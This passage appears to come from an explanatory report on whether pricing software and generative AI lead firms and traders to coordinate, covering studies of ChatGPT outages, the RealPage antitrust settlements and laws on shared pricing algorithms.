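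People can reach a similar outcome in about the same time. *Learning to Coordinate* (Byrne and de Roos, 2019) studied 15 years of petrol prices in Perth, Australia. Over about three years, the largest firms used price leadership and experiments to establish focal points, including a regular weekday for raising prices and cuts of a standard size. Margins rose as rivals followed the pattern. A slow rise in margins therefore does not show that software is responsible, so an investigator would need to know how firms set prices as well as how prices moved.

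### Trading when ChatGPT is unavailable

Generative AI services occasionally go down for a few hours, which lets researchers compare a market with and without a tool that many traders share. *When AI Fails* (Cao, Wang and Yang, 2026) makes this comparison for cryptocurrencies. Ballestero and colleagues cite it as field evidence that access to generative AI produced algorithmic monoculture.

*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) studied US stocks during 21 complete ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024. For each of the 2,340 stocks in the final sample, it compared every five-minute interval in an outage with the same time of day on the previous five trading days. Trades by retail investors (individuals trading for themselves) fell by 6.3% during outages.

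Share prices also moved together less during ChatGPT outages. The share of variation in five-minute returns explained by the strongest common pattern within an industry fell from 20.8% in normal periods to 14.1% during outages. For the whole market, it fell from 17.0% to 11.4%. He concludes that ChatGPT makes investors' beliefs more alike, so their similar mistakes add up instead of cancelling out.

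This effect is large enough to warrant caution. A 6.3% fall in retail trades coincided with a fall of about a third in how closely share prices moved together. Either the missing trades were extraordinarily similar, or something else also changed during the outages. Professional investors also use ChatGPT, so changes in their trading may be part of the explanation. According to Singapore Management University, a study led by its professor Cheng Qiang found that trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange fell by about 6% during eight major outages in 2023.

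A more direct test gave a weaker result. If ChatGPT leads retail investors to buy or sell the same shares, the imbalance between their buying and selling should shrink when ChatGPT is unavailable. The imbalance became less steady during those periods, but its size didn't change significantly. The study also had no data on investors' questions, ChatGPT's answers or individual accounts, so it can't show that people who received similar advice made similar trades.

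Even if investors who receive the same advice traded alike, this would be similarity rather than strategic coordination. They need not be trying to match each other, and many would do better by trading differently from the crowd.

Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, studied programs on the Ethereum blockchain that profit from price differences and from the order of other people's transactions. On the day of an eight-hour AI outage, the number of operators releasing new trading code fell by about a third, but programs already in use kept trading as before. These programs have to act within milliseconds, so they can't wait for a language model, which takes seconds to respond.

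Programs written with an AI assistant keep running when the assistant is down, so an outage can't show whether programs written with the same assistant behave alike. Researchers would instead have to compare the trades of programs written with different assistants, but the blockchain doesn't record which assistant a programmer used.

### RealPage and landlords' private data

According to the US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), two RealPage software products used private data from competing landlords, including signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy, to recommend rents. The government also alleged that the software had rules that tended to push rents up, and that landlords discussed pricing strategies at RealPage's user meetings.

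These allegations combine communication, a common tool and pooled data. High rents among RealPage's customers could have come from any of the three, or from a housing shortage. No trial determined the cause, because RealPage settled without admitting wrongdoing. National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* quotes RealPage's side defending the company's past use of private data, which it described as aggregated and anonymised.

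A federal court approved the settlement in May 2026, according to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026). Under the terms in the US Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), RealPage's software can't use rivals' private data to recommend a particular rent, with narrow exceptions. RealPage can train its models on such data only if they are at least 12 months old and don't come from a lease that is still in effect.

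A model trained on old data could still learn how rents in one city tend to respond to demand, so the settlement also limits geographic detail. RealPage's three existing AI models can't learn about differences between areas smaller than a state, and any future model trained on rivals' private data can't learn about differences within the country at all. RealPage can use private data on rents to train only one model, which predicts whether tenants will renew their leases.

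The settlement restricts the use of a common tool as well as pooled information, even when no private data are involved. If a building has too little history, RealPage can create an artificial demand curve for it, but can't use the same curve for buildings with different owners in the same metropolitan area. Two landlords with identical curves could arrive at similar rents without seeing each other's data.

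Other terms change the software's action space. Any limit on the daily change in a recommended rent must be the same for increases and decreases. If the software could raise a rent by up to 5% a day but cut it by no more than 2%, a maximum increase followed by a maximum cut would leave the rent 2.9% higher. The software must also let landlords go as far below its usual price range as above it, and RealPage can't stop them from rejecting a recommendation.

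The US Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for the landlord Willow Bridge, filed in July, is stricter about software the landlord develops itself.

| | RealPage's software | Willow Bridge's own software |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals' private data for recommending rents | barred, with narrow exceptions | barred |
| Rivals' private data for training | allowed if old enough | barred |
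| Public data, such as advertised rents | allowed | allowed |

Willow Bridge could still license RealPage's software, and so use models trained on rivals' older data, but it couldn't agree with another landlord, "expressly or tacitly", to use a particular product. A tacit agreement would be hard to prove, since two landlords may choose the same product because it is the best known.

Renters brought a separate case. Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, reported in November that a federal court had approved their settlement with RealPage and landlords. The official website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, notes that the defendants deny wrongdoing and that the court did not decide who was right. The payment therefore does not measure how much the software raised rents.

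### What laws and officials treat as the problem

US competition law focuses on agreements, so it distinguishes between pooling private data and merely using similar software. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court rejected a claim about Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software. The software did not pass one hotel's confidential data to another, and the hotels were free to ignore its recommendations.

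Sharing an algorithm can still be illegal if it is part of an agreement. In 2024, in a case about another supplier of rent-setting software, the US competition agencies argued that competitors can fix prices through a shared algorithm even if they sometimes depart from its recommendations. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on agreements between competitors, feeding public data into pricing software is generally lawful, but combining rivals' sensitive information in one supplier's tool may amount to collusion.

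Some US states have gone further and passed laws on shared pricing algorithms. California's Assembly Bill 325, which took effect in January 2026, defines a common pricing algorithm as one used by two or more parties that relies on competitors' data, public or private, to influence prices. The law bars firms from using such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade and from coercing others into adopting the prices it recommends. In October 2025, New York passed a law restricting landlords' use of software that combines several owners' data to recommend rents.

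Officials also expect firms to check their own AI tools for coordination. Ballestero and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a US Department of Justice official, who said in 2026 that a company's oversight of AI isn't mature if nobody asks whether a tool helps it coordinate with competitors. Firms can check for pooled data, which leave a record, more easily than they can check whether two models happen to respond to prices in the same way.

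Financial regulators worry about traders making similar decisions, even when the traders have no agreement and nobody gains from the similarity. Gary Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, warned in 2023 that traders who rely on the same model or data supplier could make similar decisions and leave markets more fragile. He listed similar warnings from the International Monetary Fund, the Bank of England and other institutions. A ban on sharing private data would do little to reduce this risk, because traders can receive the same advice from a model that uses only public information. Such a ban would also do little to stop two landlords from receiving the same advice when they separately ask one language model to set a rent from advertised prices.
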